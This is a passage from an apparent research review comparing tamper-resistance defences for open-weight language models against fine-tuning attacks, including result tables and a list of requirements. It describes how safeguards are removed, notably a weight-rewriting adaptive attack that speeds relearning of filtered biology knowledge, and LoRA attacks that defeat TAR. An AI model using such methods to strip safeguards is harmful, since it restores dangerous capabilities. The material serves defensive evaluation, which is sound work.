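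The third proposal is to train against a wider variety of simulated attacks. TAR became much more resistant to one kind of attack after its designers added that kind to the simulations, but it failed against LoRA, which they had left out. Each new kind makes training more expensive, and attackers can look for one the developer omitted. Casper and colleagues list several changes that can weaken safety, including deleting weights, merging models and storing weights less precisely. Nobody has yet tested tamper-resistant training against deliberate attacks of these kinds.

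Finally, researchers could study models that never learned a subject, such as those trained on filtered data, and train other models to resemble them internally. Current methods mostly push activations towards noise or random directions, which may not resemble ignorance. Researchers still know little about what ignorance looks like inside a model.

Copying an ignorant model's outputs is not enough, as Lee and colleagues found with their bilingual model. Glarou and Jaggi tried pushing their model's medical predictions towards those of a small model trained only on filtered text, but simply making the predictions worse gave a better balance between resistance and general ability. Using a large ignorant model as a guide also has a practical difficulty, since a developer who has already trained one could release it instead.

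### An attack fitted to the defence

Any combination that includes filtering depends on how well filtering withstands attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested this on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They used the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, the product a × b stays the same if a doubles and b halves, but a training step then changes a and b by different amounts than it would have before. An attacker can therefore rewrite a model in an equivalent form that learns faster.

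The researchers fine-tuned the models on biology questions for 293 steps. The next table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Rewriting the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of its disadvantage on the held-out ones. Rewriting the unfiltered model to learn more slowly increased the steps it needed to reach 60% on the training questions from 125 to 225, and it finished below the original filtered model on the held-out questions. Slow learning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

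The results do not fully support the claim by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues that the filtered models' resistance is an artefact of how their weights are written. On held-out questions, the better test of restored knowledge, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, although results varied by about as much between runs. The unfiltered model was also left in its original form, and it too might learn faster after rewriting. The attack was short, and the mathematical argument applies fully only to the simplest training algorithm. Still, the results are good evidence that an attack designed for an ordinary model can make a defence look stronger than it is.

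### A list of requirements

The team that developed RepNoise proposed four "immunization conditions" in 2024. Resistance means that a model never becomes harmful under fine-tuning, or does so only after a stated number of steps. Stability means that it still performs well on harmless tasks. Generalisation means that it also resists attacks using harmful text that the defender didn't have. Trainability means that users can still fine-tune it for harmless purposes. The team made trainability optional to avoid ruling out promising methods, but warned that people might prefer undefended models if defended ones were hard to adapt.

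These conditions apply to any single defence, and the table adds seven for combinations. The last column shows whether each requirement comes from published work or is inferred from the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Requirement | What a combination would have to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | The capability stays below a stated level for a stated budget | RepNoise's designers |
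| Stability | Little loss on varied tests, including related subjects | RepNoise's designers; the range of tests is inferred |
| Generalisation | Resistance to harmful text that the defender did not use | RepNoise's designers |
| Trainability | Harmless fine-tuning still works | RepNoise's designers, as an option |
| Tests of each part | The combination outlasts its strongest part under the same attack | Inferred |
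| Long attacks | Results for 100,000 to 1 million steps | Inferred |
| Full recovery curves | Scores throughout the attack, alongside a model that never saw the material | Inferred |
| Staged attacks | Resistance to fine-tuning followed by retrieval | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Adaptive attacks | Resistance to attackers who know how the defence works | Rosati, Carbo and colleagues |
| Second-party tests | Similar results when other researchers attack the model | Casper and colleagues |
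| Larger models | The advantage persists as models grow | O'Brien and colleagues; Glarou and Jaggi |

The budget of 100,000 to 1 million steps is 10 to 100 times the length of the longest attack on Deep Ignorance, which ran for 10,000 steps. For a model of the same size, that many steps would cost roughly $240 to $3,100 in GPU time, which many attackers could afford. O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. A longer test also needs more text. Their attack went through its biology papers twice, so an attack 100 times as long would go through the same papers 200 times and might mostly test memorisation.

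Generalisation matters because, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out, a defender can neither see nor change the data an attacker will use later. Larger models matter because a safeguard may look stronger or weaker in a small model than it would in a large one. The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times to 20 times, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering's advantage over unlearning did too. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the largest filtered model needed fewer tokens to recover than the smallest. Neither study included a model with more than 2 billion weights.

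### How the published combinations compare

The next table compares the three most promising combinations on the requirements where they differ most. All three studies published recovery curves.

| Combination | Tests of each part | Longest fine-tuning attack | Staged attack | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Yes | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Failed | 6.9 billion weights |
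| Filtering and suppression | Yes, fully only at the smallest size | About 16 million tokens | None reported | 1.03 billion weights |
| Unlearning and distillation | Unlearning only | 500 steps | None reported | At most 500 million weights |

Filtering combined with circuit breaking has faced the hardest tests. It meets the stability requirement on the general benchmarks its designers used, but has only partly met the generalisation requirement. The filter's word list came from the same collection of papers that O'Brien and colleagues later used for the attack, so an attacker with different papers might find gaps in the filter. Filtering alone seems to leave a model trainable. After further training on harmless multiple-choice questions, the filtered model improved by 7.6 points on a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 9.7 for the unfiltered model. There is no similar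 result for the combination, and circuit breaking would probably not survive such training.

Filtering with suppression has better evidence of generalisation, because Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical web pages and attacked with research papers. It also has the clearest evidence that the second method adds resistance to fine-tuning. But it has faced much smaller attacks, and its designers did not test whether users could still fine-tune the model for other purposes. Unlearning with distillation has faced the shortest attacks, though Lee and colleagues varied the learning rate and reported the most successful one.

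No independent group has published a test of any of the three full combinations. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attacked a filtered model without circuit breaking. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues rebuilt only defences that developers apply after pretraining. Independent tests matter because designers' own results have often been too favourable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds another example, with attacks on TAR and on SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Other researchers could start with filtering and circuit breaking, since O'Brien and colleagues have released models that combine the two.
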